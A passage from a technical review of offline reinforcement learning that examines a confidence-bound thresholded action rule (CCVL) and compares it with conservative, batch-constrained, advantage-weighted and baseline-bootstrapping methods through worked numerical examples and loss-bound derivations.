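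They also do not give a version of equation 5 for upper bounds, although they describe using both kinds of bound in their fine-tuning experiments. An obvious candidate would reverse the sign of the penalty, raising the values of unfamiliar actions.

To estimate the state counts, they use the features φ(s), the numbers that the last layer of the network computes from a state:

$$\frac{1}{n(s)} \approx \phi(s)^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\phi(s)$$

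The matrix Φ contains the features of every state in the dataset. If each state had its own feature, the formula would be exact, giving 0.04 for a state with 25 visits. Network features overlap, so a new screen that resembles many recorded ones also gets a small value, as if the agent had visited it often.

### A network that takes δ as an input

The network's design comes from distributional reinforcement learning. An implicit quantile network takes a number between 0 and 1 as an extra input and returns the corresponding quantile of the random future reward. Hong and colleagues build on this design but feed in δ and train with their own objective, so that the output reflects missing data instead of random outcomes. Each training step has four parts:

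1. Draw δ at random, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely.
2. Draw several pairs of δ₁ and δ₂, uniformly between 0 and δ.
3. Compute the loss for each pair.
4. Adjust the network to reduce the largest of these losses.

The algorithm repeats this for several values of δ at each step. Drawing only a few pairs also keeps the penalty finite in practice. But because δ is sampled uniformly, only one draw in twenty falls below 0.05 and one in a hundred below 0.01. The bounds for these small values should hold most reliably, yet they depend heavily on what the network learns from larger values of δ.

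Hong and colleagues also considered training a separate estimate for each of a few fixed values of δ. They chose a continuous input instead because they thought training on many values might help the network generalise between them. They say the computation required is on the same order as for distributional and ensemble methods.

### Choosing δ while acting

Once the agent starts acting, it keeps a probability for each of a fixed set of δ values and updates these probabilities after new observations. The intention is to favour the δ whose values fit recent transitions best. For each transition, the agent compares the estimate it had for its action with the reward it received plus the discounted value of the next state. Equation 6 in the preprint is

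$$b(h)(\delta) \propto \sum_{(s,a,r,s')\in h}\left(\hat Q(s,a,\delta) - r - \gamma\max_{a'}\hat Q(s',a',\delta)\right)^2$$

As printed, the formula makes a δ more probable when its error is larger, which is the reverse of the intended effect. If two values of δ have total squared errors of 1 and 4, the formula gives them probabilities of 20% and 80%. The paper describes the sum as a stand-in for a log-likelihood, which suggests that a minus sign and an exponential are missing. With weights of exp(−1) and exp(−4), the probabilities would be 95% and 5%.

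The corrected formula would make the agent more or less cautious depending on how its results compare with the dataset. For example, if an action ends the episode and has an average reward of 5 over 25 samples, its lower bound with α = 2 is 4.67 at δ = 0.5, 4.39 at δ = 0.1 and 4.14 at δ = 0.01. If the action also averages 5 when the agent tries it, δ = 0.5 has the smallest error and the agent becomes less cautious. If it averages only 4.1, δ = 0.01 has the smallest error and the agent becomes more cautious.

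The same δ applies in every state, so disappointing results in one part of a task make the agent more cautious everywhere. Equation 6 also scores only the lower bounds, and the thresholded rule then uses the chosen δ for the upper bounds even though their fit has not been checked. The agent can also draw large values of δ. At δ = 0.8, a lower bound needs to hold with a probability of only 20%, so passing the threshold gives little assurance that an action is safe.

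### Bounds from an ensemble

A common alternative is to train an ensemble, which is several Q-networks that learn from the same data but start from different random weights. Their estimates tend to be close where data are plentiful and to differ where data are scarce. The simplest ensemble has two networks. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Huang and Zhang, 2026) averages two estimates and subtracts a multiple of half their absolute difference. It uses a multiple of 1 throughout, which gives the smaller of the two estimates. Adding the same amount instead would give the larger one, which could serve as an upper bound.

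Such intervals come without an error probability. Hong and colleagues also object that the members of an ordinary ensemble all learn from the same objective, so their estimates are roughly equally conservative and the agent has little to choose between.

Whether an ensemble can replace CCVL's bounds depends on how well its spread tracks the real error. *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties* (Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues, 2025) describes the spread of independently trained value networks as well correlated with true error. It illustrates this with a chain of states where the dataset contains only one of two actions. An ensemble of 128 networks disagreed little near the end of the chain and most in early states, from which a policy was likely to take the unrecorded action eventually. The spread can therefore reflect gaps in the data several steps ahead, as a bound on long-run value should.

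*BCPPO* (Hou, Chen and Rui, 2026) compared spread with error directly and found almost no relation. It used five networks that predicted future cost, a measure of harm, for agents that had learned online. Across 223,607 transitions from 15 trained policies, the average rank correlation between the networks' spread and their error was −0.03. The spread scored 0.52 at identifying the largest tenth of the errors, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

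The spread did respond to missing data. Hou and colleagues removed one region of the data, retrained the networks and tested whether a high spread identified the missing region. The spread scored 0.753 on the same scale, compared with 0.585 after training on an equally large random sample. So a high spread can indicate that data are missing without indicating how wrong an estimate is. The networks predicted cost along the policies' own paths, so the result is weaker evidence about reward estimates for unfamiliar actions in offline learning.

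One likely reason for the mismatch is that all five networks trained towards the same targets, so an error in a target affected them all. Sharing targets also hides uncertainty about later states. Suppose two networks value the next state at 5 and 9, the reward is 1 and γ is 0.9. If each network uses its own value, their targets are 5.5 and 9.1. If both use the average, both targets are 7.3 and no longer reflect the difference between the two estimates.

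In *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, Singh (2026) found a similar effect in an ensemble of five networks that predict the movements of a four-legged robot. At 100 steps ahead, the spread of their predictions ranked the errors well, with a correlation of 0.90, but it was far too small. Only 4.6% of the errors were within one standard deviation, compared with 68% for a well-calibrated normal distribution. The released software gives every network the ensemble's average prediction as the input for the next step. When Singh let each network continue from its own predictions, the share rose to 33%. The networks predicted movement rather than value, and the study covered only one robot and one dataset.

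If the spread ranks the states correctly but has the wrong size, rescaling it can help. *UNIQ* (Upadhyay, 2026) divides the spread by a typical prediction error on data held back from training, because the same raw spread can mean high uncertainty in one task and low uncertainty in another. The number of standard deviations subtracted matters a great deal. Subtracting one instead of none reduced the score from 82.5 to 77.4 on a simulated walking task, but from 58.1 to 13.7 on a hopping task, with one training run for each. *UNIQ* uses a single scale factor for each task, which cannot correct a spread that ranks the states wrongly.

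Rescaling helps even less when the networks all make the same error. *Evaluation-Time Policy Switching for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this problem on a simulated hopping task, where narrow data made the ensemble overconfident about actions outside the dataset. Zou, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-VI*, note that disagreement between networks cannot reveal an error they share, and set a minimum uncertainty to allow for it. But widening every interval by the same amount would not affect the slack version of the thresholded rule, because the change cancels out.

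Suppose an action's true value is 4, but five networks all estimate it at between 7.8 and 8.2. Its lower bound is then 7.8, which passes the threshold of 7.2 in the earlier four-action example. A count-based bonus could exclude this action if it had few samples, no matter how closely the networks agreed.

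## How conservative and constrained methods choose from the same estimates

Most alternatives to the thresholded rule come from offline learning and counter the same overestimation. Hong and colleagues sort them roughly into conservative methods, which lower the estimates of unfamiliar actions, and policy-constraint methods, which keep the agent close to the behaviour policy.

The dataset in the four-action example has 400 samples of A with an average reward of 8.75, 144 of B averaging 8.70, 9 of C averaging 7.50 and 900 of D averaging 5.50. The thresholded rule with β = 0.9 chooses B. If every action ends the episode, each action's average reward is also its estimated Q-value. B then has a slightly lower estimate than A and fewer samples, so a method will prefer B to A only if it counts uncertainty in an action's favor.

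### Lowering the estimates

The simplest conservative methods subtract a margin from each estimate and take the highest result. *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues, 2022) describes several. One of them, RaMDP, subtracts κ/√n from the reward of an action with n samples. With κ = 15, this gives the lower bounds of the example, so the agent chooses A. Another, R-MIN, assigns the worst possible value to every action whose sample count is at or below a set limit. A limit of 10 rules out only C, so the agent still chooses A, while a limit of 500 rules out A, B and C, so the agent chooses D.

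Conservative Q-learning (CQL) needs no counts. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty to the usual squared difference between each estimate and its backup. In its most common form the penalty is

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal D}\left[\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\beta}[Q(s,a)]\right]$$

where $\pi_\beta$ is the behaviour policy and α sets the strength. The first term is a smooth version of the highest Q-value in the state, so training pushes down whichever actions currently look best. The second term pushes recorded actions back up, in proportion to how often the behaviour policy took them. As Levine and colleagues explain, most of the downward push falls on unfamiliar actions with high estimates, because the squared error anchors the recorded ones. CCVL's penalty is an adaptation of this one.

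Minimising the whole objective for the example gives these values:

| α | A | B | C | D | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.75 | 8.70 | 7.50 | 5.50 | A |
| 0.1 | 8.66 | 8.40 | 6.57 | 5.60 | A |
| 1 | 7.69 | 6.96 | 4.55 | 6.28 | A |
| 5 | 6.75 | 5.84 | 3.23 | 6.89 | D |

C's estimate falls fastest because C makes up only 0.6% of the data. D's estimate rises because D is the most common action, and it becomes the highest once α exceeds about 3.9, even though the data clearly show that D is the worst of the four actions.

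With α = 1, D's estimate of 6.28 is even above its upper bound of 6.00. CCVL's penalty can cause the same overestimation of common actions. Kumar and colleagues prove that the penalty without its second term gives a lower bound for every action if α is large enough. They accept the overestimation because the second term reduces underestimation and preserves the lower bound on the policy's average value in each state. Under the thresholded rule, however, the overestimate can admit a poor action. With β = 0.8, D would pass on CQL's estimates (6.28 against a threshold of 6.15) but fail on its count-based lower bound (5.00 against 6.40).

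CQL's penalty also depends on the proportions in the dataset, not its size. A dataset ten times as large, with the same averages and proportions, would produce the same table, although every confidence interval would be less than a third as wide. Kumar and colleagues show that the α needed for a valid lower bound shrinks as data accumulate, but the designer has to reduce it.

The line between conservative and policy-constraint methods is blurred, because CQL also limits how far the policy moves from the data. Kumar and colleagues prove that maximising its penalised values is equivalent to maximising the return estimated from the dataset, minus a multiple of this distance from the behaviour policy:

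$$D(\pi,\pi_\beta)(s) = \sum_a \pi(a|s)\left(\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_\beta(a|s)} - 1\right)$$

The distance is 0.6 for a policy that always takes D, 2.6 for one that always takes A, 9.1 for B and 160 for C. A strong penalty therefore favors D only because it is the most frequent action.

### Filtering by frequency instead of value

Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) restricts the choice of actions directly. Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, give a version for problems with a finite list of actions. They train a network G to imitate the dataset, so that G(a|s) estimates the probability that the behaviour policy takes action a in state s. The agent then chooses

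$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_{a\,:\,G(a|s)/\max_{a'}G(a'|s)\,>\,\tau} Q(s,a)$$

It discards every action that is too rare relative to the most common one, then takes the remaining action with the highest estimated value.

Judging by the sample counts, A is 0.44 times as common as D, B is 0.16 times as common and C is 0.01 times as common. At τ = 0.3, the value Fujimoto and colleagues use in their experiments, A and D remain and the agent chooses A. At τ = 0.5 only D remains, so the agent has to take the poor action that is most common in the data. At τ = 0 the method becomes ordinary Q-learning, which also chooses A, so no value of τ makes the agent choose B.

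The filter has the same form as the thresholded rule's, but its cutoff is a fraction of the highest frequency rather than of the highest lower bound. Unlike lower bounds, frequencies are never negative, so the most common action qualifies for any τ below 1. They also do not change when a designer adds a constant to every reward. The filter doesn't rely on accurate value estimates, so it can exclude a rare action that every network in an ensemble overvalues.

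However, an agent can have plenty of data on an action that is relatively rare. Suppose the dataset were 100 times as large and C averaged 12 over its 900 samples. Its interval would run from 11.5 to 12.5, well above those of the other actions, and the thresholded rule would choose it. C would still be only 1% as common as D, so BCQ with τ = 0.3 would discard it however much data the designer collected in the same proportions.

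The frequency filter works best when the behaviour policy is competent, because a common action is then likely to be a good one. But it also keeps the agent close to that policy. In the Atari tests by Fujimoto and colleagues, BCQ mostly only matched the behaviour policy with its random moves removed. They describe this as closer to "robust imitation" than to true offline learning.

BCQ also applies the filter during training. In the earlier column of cells, the filter would exclude the unrecorded move up from cell 3, so the backup for cell 2 would use the correct value of 1 instead of the false 1.5. The thresholded rule only governs how the agent acts, so the learning method has to keep such errors out of both bounds.

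With continuous actions, such as steering angles, an agent can't list every action and check its frequency. The original version of BCQ draws several actions from a model of the data, adjusts each slightly and takes the one with the highest estimated value. Without the adjustment, this is the candidate-sampling method that Park and colleagues compared with other forms of extraction. In that method, the number of draws controls how closely the agent imitates the data. In the four-action example, one draw reproduces the behaviour policy. With more draws, the agent chooses A whenever it is among them, which has a probability of 80% for five draws and 96% for ten.

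### Soft constraints

Other methods discourage departures from the data without setting a cutoff. Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, start from the problem of improving on the behaviour policy as much as possible while staying within a fixed distance of it. They measure the distance by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The solution is

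$$\pi(a|s) \propto \pi_\beta(a|s)\,\exp\left(\frac{Q(s,a)-V(s)}{\lambda}\right)$$

Here V(s) is the average value of the behaviour policy's choices, which is 6.72 in the example, and Q(s,a) − V(s) is called the action's advantage. Q and V both assume that the agent follows the behaviour policy afterwards. The temperature λ controls how strongly the advantage counts. In practice, the agent trains a policy network to imitate the recorded actions, weighting each one by the exponential term.

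Peng and colleagues cap these weights because they can become very large. With λ = 0.1, each sample of A would otherwise have a weight of more than 600 million.

A behaviour-cloning penalty is another soft constraint. ("Behaviour cloning" is another name for imitating recorded actions.) The agent maximises the estimated value of its own actions plus a bonus for giving the recorded actions a high probability. For a single state with a finite list of actions, the objective can take the form

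$$\sum_a \pi(a|s)\,Q(s,a) + w\sum_a \pi_\beta(a|s)\log\pi(a|s)$$

where w sets the strength of the constraint. Both methods give a probability for each action:

| Policy | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour policy | 27.5% | 9.9% | 0.6% | 61.9% |
| Advantage weighting, λ = 10 | 33.3% | 11.9% | 0.7% | 54.1% |
| Advantage weighting, λ = 1 | 69.6% | 23.8% | 0.4% | 6.1% |
| Cloning penalty, w = 10 | 33.4% | 12.0% | 0.7% | 53.9% |
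| Cloning penalty, w = 1 | 62.6% | 20.2% | 0.4% | 16.8% |

Neither method rules out any recorded action, so both sometimes take D. B does fairly well because it has a high average and the behaviour policy sometimes chose it, and the width of its interval has no effect.

The two methods differ more when actions are continuous. Advantage weighting uses only the values of recorded actions. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*, a paper about agents that learn to reach specified goals, uses it for this reason. A cloning penalty also requires a value estimate for the policy's current action, which may not be in the data. For example, if the recorded steering angle is 0, the estimated value rises by 2 per degree, and the penalty is the squared distance in degrees, then value minus penalty is highest at 1 degree. If the estimated slope is wrong, the agent steers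 the wrong way or too far.

Advantage weighting can still favor the wrong actions if the advantages are poorly estimated. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) estimates an action's advantage as the value of the next state minus the value of the current one, and notes that this is biased when outcomes are random. For example, suppose the current state is worth 5, and an action leads to a state worth 10 half the time and 0 otherwise. With λ = 1, transitions to the better state have a weight of e⁵, or about 148, and transitions to the worse state have a weight near 0. The average weight is about 74, compared with 1 for an action that always leads to a state worth 5. The agent therefore imitates the risky action far more strongly, although both actions have the same expected value.

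Neither method needs a separate model of the behaviour policy. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes this as an advantage for online fine-tuning, because the agent can add new transitions to its dataset and continue training.

### Copying the behaviour policy where data are scarce

Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, use the behaviour policy as a fallback. In their method, SPIBB, if an action has fewer than a minimum number m of samples in a state, the new policy gives it the same probability as the behaviour policy did. The remaining probability goes to the well-sampled action with the highest estimated value.

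With m = 200, B and C keep their probabilities of 9.9% and 0.6%, and A receives the other 89.5%. With m = 100, only C keeps its old probability, and A receives 99.4%. With m = 500, D is the only well-sampled action, so it receives the 61.9% it already had and the policy does not change.

SPIBB thus takes C exactly as often as before, whereas the thresholded rule with β = 0.9 never takes it. The two methods are also "safe" in different senses. Laroche and colleagues want the new policy to perform at least about as well as the behaviour policy with high probability, and copying the behaviour policy where the estimates are uncertain prevents new mistakes there. The thresholded rule doesn't compare the new policy with the behaviour policy, and can drop a rare action that worked well under the behaviour policy.

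Laroche and colleagues prove a limit on how much worse than the behaviour policy the new policy can be. The limit shrinks as m grows, but it is useful only with a great deal of data. Scholl and colleagues calculate how large m must be for a simulated boat on a river, a problem with only 25 states and 5 actions. The behaviour policy scores about 30, and guaranteeing with 95% probability that the new policy scores at most 8 less would require an m of about 1.8 million. With m that large, the method would leave the behaviour policy unchanged on almost any realistic dataset.

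A variant of SPIBB lets the agent lower the probability of a rare action but not raise it. In the example with m = 200, the agent would move all the probability to A. Laroche and colleagues have no safety proof for this variant, though it was even safer than the original in their experiments.

*Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) replaces the minimum count with a limit on how far the policy can move in each state. The size of each change in an action's probability is weighted in proportion to the uncertainty about that action, and the weighted changes in a state must total no more than ε. Suppose the half-widths in the example serve as the weights. Each unit of probability moved from D to A then adds 0.5 + 0.75 = 1.25 to the total. If ε is 0.5, at most 40 percentage points can move, which leaves A with 67.5% and D with 21.9%.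 Moving the same amount from D to C would give a total of 2.2.

Nadjahi and colleagues described these soft variants as provably safe, and *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) repeated the claim. Scholl and colleagues showed that the proof relies on the false assumption that the average uncertainty about the next state and action is less than 1/γ times the uncertainty about the current ones.

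Their counterexample is a state with a single action that leads to one of several end states with equal probability. With two end states, 100 visits to the starting state give each end state about 50, so the uncertainty at each end state is about 1.41 times as large as at the starting state. This breaks the assumption for any discount factor above 0.71, and adding end states breaks it for lower discount factors too. The assumption also failed on randomly generated test problems, where Scholl and colleagues found no behaviour policy and dataset that satisfied it everywhere for any discount factor above 0.6.

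Adding a condition repairs the guarantee. In every state, the new policy's actions must have an average value at least as high as the behaviour policy's, judged by the returns in the dataset. With high probability, the loss is then at most $\varepsilon G_{max}/(1-\gamma)$, where $G_{max}$ is the largest possible size of the total discounted reward. For $G_{max}$ = 40, γ = 0.95 and ε = 0.01, the limit is 8. The counterexample invalidates the original proof but does not show that the soft variants perform badly. In tests, the version without the added condition did slightly better than the version with it.

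SPIBB also needs to know the behaviour policy, which is a problem if the data record doctors' decisions. *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* (Sharma, Benac and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by letting the agent defer to whoever was making the decisions before. Its method, Decision Points RL, allows an action only if it has at least m samples and its estimated value is no lower than the behaviour policy's average in that state. If no action qualifies, the agent defers.

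With m = 100, this method admits A and B, as the thresholded rule does with β = 0.9. It excludes C because it has too few samples and D because its average is below 6.72. The agent then chooses A, which has the higher average of the two, while the thresholded rule chooses B, which has the higher upper bound. With m = 500, no action qualifies and the agent defers. Deferring would also suit the thresholded rule when it admits no actions.

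Sharma and colleagues also raise an objection to lower bounds that applies to the thresholded rule. Suppose 400 samples of an action lead to 400 different states, each seen once. The agent has 400 complete returns for this action, enough for a half-width of 0.75 in the example. But a method that backs up lower bounds subtracts the margin for a single sample, 15, from the value of every next state. The action looks very uncertain and will probably miss the threshold, despite good evidence of its value.

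### Optimism within a fixed distance

Optimistic actor-critic resembles the thresholded rule more closely because it also uses both bounds. Ciosek, Loftin and colleagues designed it for agents that learn online with continuous actions (*Better Exploration with Optimistic Actor-Critic*, 2019). The agent trains a cautious policy on a lower bound but collects data with a separate exploration policy, which maximises an upper bound while staying within a fixed KL divergence of the cautious policy.

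Ciosek and colleagues introduced the upper bound because a policy trained only on the cautious lower bound can concentrate around a false peak and seldom try the actions that would reveal the error. Ordinary random exploration is also inefficient because it tries actions on both sides of the current policy equally often, although earlier versions of the policy have usually explored one side already.

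The two policies are normal distributions over actions. The agent approximates the upper bound by a straight line around the cautious policy's mean, which gives an exact formula for the exploration policy. With a single action dimension, the formula is

$$\mu_E = \mu_T \pm \sigma\sqrt{2d}$$

where $\mu_T$ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the cautious policy, d is the largest permitted divergence, and the sign follows the direction in which the upper bound rises. If the cautious policy sets a throttle to 0.50 on average with a standard deviation of 0.10, and d is 0.02, the exploration policy averages 0.52 or 0.48. The steepness of the upper bound makes no difference.

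The distance limit keeps the agent where the straight-line approximation is accurate and makes disastrous actions less likely. It does not check the value of actions, so it allows a throttle of 0.52 even if the lower bound there is terrible, and for now it rules out 0.90 however good the lower bound there is.

In a discrete version of the four-action example, suppose the cautious policy gives each action a probability proportional to the exponential of its lower bound: 61% for A, 35% for B, 0.3% for C and 3% for D. Maximising the average upper bound within a KL divergence of 0.13 from this policy changes the probabilities to 50%, 46%, 4% and 0.1%. B gains the most probability, but C becomes 16 times as likely. With a limit of about 1.8, C would be the most likely choice at 41%. The thresholded rule with β = 0.9 excludes C completely because its lower bound is too low.

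The distance constraint is easier to apply to continuous actions than the thresholded rule. The thresholded rule would have to find the best lower bound among infinitely many actions, then search the set of actions it admits, which could form several separate regions. Hong and colleagues restrict their method to finite lists of actions and leave continuous ones to future work.

### The methods compared

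| Method | What it maximises | What it excludes | What it needs to know | Choice in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholded rule | Upper bound | Actions with a lower bound below β times the best | Both bounds for every action | B (β = 0.9) |
| Subtracted margin (RaMDP) | Lower bound | Nothing outright | Sample counts | A (κ = 15) |
| CQL | Penalised value estimate | Nothing outright | Recorded actions | A (α = 1), D (α = 5) |
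| Discrete BCQ | Estimated value | Actions at most τ times as frequent as the commonest | Estimated frequencies | A (τ = 0.3), D (τ = 0.5) |
| Advantage-weighted regression | Weighted likelihood of recorded actions | Actions absent from the data | Advantages of recorded actions | A 70%, B 24%, D 6% (λ = 1) |
| Cloning penalty | Estimated value plus likelihood of recorded actions | Nothing outright | Values of the actions it proposes | A 63%, B 20%, D 17% (w = 1) |
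| SPIBB | Estimated value | Changes to the probabilities of rare actions | Sample counts and the behaviour policy | A 89%, B 10%, C 1% (m = 200) |
| Decision Points RL | Estimated value | Rare actions and those worse than the behaviour policy's average | Sample counts and values under the behaviour policy | A (m = 100) |
| Optimistic actor-critic | Upper bound | Policies too far from a cautious one | Both bounds near the cautious policy | A 50%, B 46%, C 4% (discrete counterpart) |

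## Proofs about a fixed policy: what the threshold guarantees over many steps

Even with correct bounds, the chosen action is guaranteed to be worth at least β times the best lower bound only if the agent plays optimally from the next state onwards. An agent that keeps following the thresholded rule may instead accept a small shortfall at each step, and its return depends on how these shortfalls add up. The simplest case to analyse is a fixed policy, where the agent uses the same bounds and the same δ throughout and doesn't learn from experience.

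### Adding up the shortfalls

The derivation below is not in Hong and colleagues' paper, but each step is standard. Write L(s,a) for the lower bound of an action and M(s) for the highest lower bound in a state. The slack version of the rule takes only actions with L(s,a) ≥ M(s) − ε. The lower bounds have to meet one condition:

$$L(s,a) \le r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[M(s')]$$

That is, an action's lower bound must not exceed its true average reward plus the discounted best lower bound in the next state. For an admitted action, L(s,a) is also at least M(s) − ε, and putting the two inequalities together gives

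$$r(s,a) \ge M(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[M(s')] - \varepsilon$$

Now add up the rewards of all steps, multiplying the reward t steps ahead by $\gamma^t$. The −γM(s′) from one step cancels the M(s′) from the next, so only the first M and the slacks remain:

$$V^\pi(s) \ge M(s) - \varepsilon(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots) = M(s) - \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

Here $V^\pi(s)$ is the policy's actual average return from state s. A purely pessimistic agent has ε = 0, so its average return is at least M(s). With γ = 0.99, each unit of slack can reduce the total return by 100 units, so the slack of 0.8 in the four-action example would permit a loss of 80 in a long task.

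The fraction β allows a gap of (1 − β)M(s), which differs between states. If M is never negative, this gap is at most (1 − β) times the largest lower bound $M_{max}$, and that product can take the place of ε:

$$V^\pi(s) \ge M(s) - \frac{1-\beta}{1-\gamma}M_{max}$$

With β = 0.9 and γ = 0.99, the permitted loss is ten times the largest lower bound. If rewards are never negative, any policy earns at least zero, so this guarantee adds nothing. The formula gives a positive guarantee only if β is greater than γ, and only in states where M is high enough.

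A guarantee is easier to obtain for short tasks. If rewards are never negative and the task ends after at most H decisions, the policy earns at least $\beta^H M(s)$. The proof works backwards from the last decision. If the agent earns at least a share $\beta^{H-1}$ of the best lower bound from the next state on, then from the current state it earns at least $\beta^{H-1}$ times r + γE[M(s′)], and the filter ensures that r + γE[M(s′)] is at least βM(s). The share shrinks with each decision because the threshold is relative to the current state. After a poor choice, the best remaining action may be worse, and the rule then allows a further 10% below that.

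The table gives the guaranteed share of the best lower bound for an agent that starts where M is highest and never receives a negative reward:

| β | Endless task, γ = 0.9 | Endless task, γ = 0.99 | At most 10 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 50% | 0 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0 | 90% |
| 0.995 | 95% | 50% | 95% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 90% | 99% |

These are worst cases, in which the agent uses the whole slack at every step. An identity in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the exact difference for any policy:

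$$V^\pi(s_0) - M(s_0) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[r(s,a) + \gamma M(s') - M(s)\big]$$

The average runs over the states that the policy visits, with less weight on later visits. If the average bracket in every state is at least zero, the policy earns at least M everywhere. *Policy Improvement via Imitation of Multiple Oracles* (2020) also proves this for tasks of fixed length. In the slack version, the average bracket in every state is at least −ε, which gives the earlier bound again. The identity also shows that this bound is too pessimistic for a policy that seldom uses its slack. A policy that uses its full slack on a twentieth of its weighted visits, and none on the rest, loses at most a twentieth of ε/(1 − γ).

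### The same factor in older results

The factor 1/(1 − γ) has long appeared in results about imperfect value estimates. *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions* (Singh and Yee, 1994) bounds the loss of an agent that acts greedily on such estimates. If every state's estimated value is within ε of the optimal value, the agent loses at most 2γε/(1 − γ) compared with optimal play. If every Q-value is within ε of $Q^*$, it loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ). The 2 arises because the best action's estimate may be ε too low while the chosen action's is ε too high. The lecture notes *Upper bounds on policy loss* derive the Q-value bound by adding a loss of up to 2ε at the current step to γ times the largest possible loss from the next state.

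*On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) extends the first bound to agents that score the next state by a measure of risk instead of its average value. The bound keeps the same form, so the factor remains even when the agent is more cautious about random outcomes.

A similar argument bounds how much worse the thresholded rule can be than an optimal policy. Let w be the largest gap between an optimal action's $Q^*$ and its lower bound. Then the chosen action is at most w + ε worse than the best one, and the total loss is at most (w + ε)/(1 − γ). If the lower bounds also meet the condition in the derivation, the loss is at most w + ε/(1 − γ), because M(s) is within w of the optimal value. For w = 1, ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the first formula gives 101 and the second gives 2. The improvement is smaller than it looks, because w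 usually grows with the length of the task too.

Designers of agents with ranked goals faced the problem of accumulating slack before CCVL existed. Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, consider a car that can drive itself on some roads. A driver who isn't tired may want to minimise travel time but accept a slightly longer trip to use more of those roads. The agent filters and chooses actions as in Skalse and colleagues' method, with a slack η in place of the tolerance τ. Wray and colleagues prove that the total loss on the first goal is at most η/(1 − γ), so they set η = (1 − γ)Δ to limit the loss to Δ.

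With γ = 0.99, a driver who can spare ten minutes in total can give up only six seconds per decision. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* describes slacks this small as generally too tight to express what users want. It also cites an earlier observation that an agent with larger slacks can still be useful in practice, although the guarantee no longer applies. The same applies to a thresholded rule with β = 0.9 and γ = 0.99.

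The two methods differ in how they calculate the second value. In Wray and colleagues' method, the backup for the second goal includes only actions that the first goal allows. CCVL's backup for upper bounds takes the maximum over all actions in the next state, including those the filter will discard there.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent must choose between X and Y. X ends the episode and has bounds of 7.5 and 9.5. Y gives no immediate reward and leads to the four-action state. Ignoring any margin for Y itself, Y's lower bound is 0.9 × 8.0 = 7.2 and its upper bound is 0.9 × 12.5 = 11.25, where 12.5 is C's upper bound. Both actions pass the filter with β = 0.9, and the agent takes Y because its upper bound is higher. In the four-action state, the filter excludes C and the agent takes B. If the backup had considered only admitted actions, Y's upper bound would have been 0.9 × 9.95 = 8.96, and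 the agent would have taken X.

### Collect or wait

A task with one state and two actions can show the worst case. "Collect" gives a reward of 1 and ends the task. "Wait" gives a reward of 0 and returns the agent to the same state. With γ = 0.99, waiting once and then collecting is worth 0.99, only 0.01 less than collecting immediately.

Suppose the agent knows the exact result of collecting, but its estimate for waiting carries a bonus of 0.012. The lower bound for waiting is 0.99 × 1 − 0.012 = 0.978. The upper bound U satisfies U = 0.99U + 0.012, because waiting again has the highest upper bound in the next state, so U = 1.2. U is much larger than the bonus because each return to the state adds the bonus again.

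With β = 0.9, the required lower bound is 0.9, so waiting passes. Its upper bound of 1.2 is above the 1 for collecting, so the agent waits. It returns to the same state with the same bounds, so it keeps waiting and never collects the reward. Both bounds are correct, since the true $Q^*$ of waiting is 0.99. In the identity above, the bracket is 0 + 0.99 − 1 = −0.01 on every visit, so each wait loses only 0.01, but dividing by 1 − γ gives a total loss of 1, the whole reward.

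A pessimistic agent would collect at once. A purely optimistic agent would wait, as the filtered agent does, so the filter gives no protection here. The failure doesn't require an unusual bonus. Waiting has the higher upper bound whenever the bonus exceeds 0.01, and it passes the filter up to a bonus of 0.09. With CCVL's count-based bonus, α = 1 and δ = 0.05, this range corresponds to about 370 to 30,000 recorded waits. With fewer, the filter excludes waiting, and with more, the agent correctly ranks it below collecting.

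Any β above 0.978 would exclude waiting in this case. The general requirement that β exceed γ is stricter because it must allow for upper bounds that are too high for other reasons, such as network errors. Redrawing δ can also break the loop. If the bonus is 0.012 at δ = 0.05, drawing a δ above about 0.125 lowers the bonus below 0.01, and the agent collects.

The problem arises when the agent returns to the same state. *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (2026) considers an agent that changes its policy in only one state. Switching to the action with the highest Q-value is the best possible change if the agent can't return to that state, but not necessarily if it can. The Q-value counts the new action only once, but an agent that returns takes it again. In the example, waiting once is worth 0.99 and waiting forever is worth nothing.

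A smaller discount factor would make the guarantee look better without necessarily improving behavior. Singh and Yee warn that a policy can lose little discounted reward and still fail at the task. With γ = 0.9, a goal worth 1 that is 50 steps away has a discounted value of about 0.005, so a policy that never reaches it loses only that much discounted reward.

### What CCVL's theorems cover

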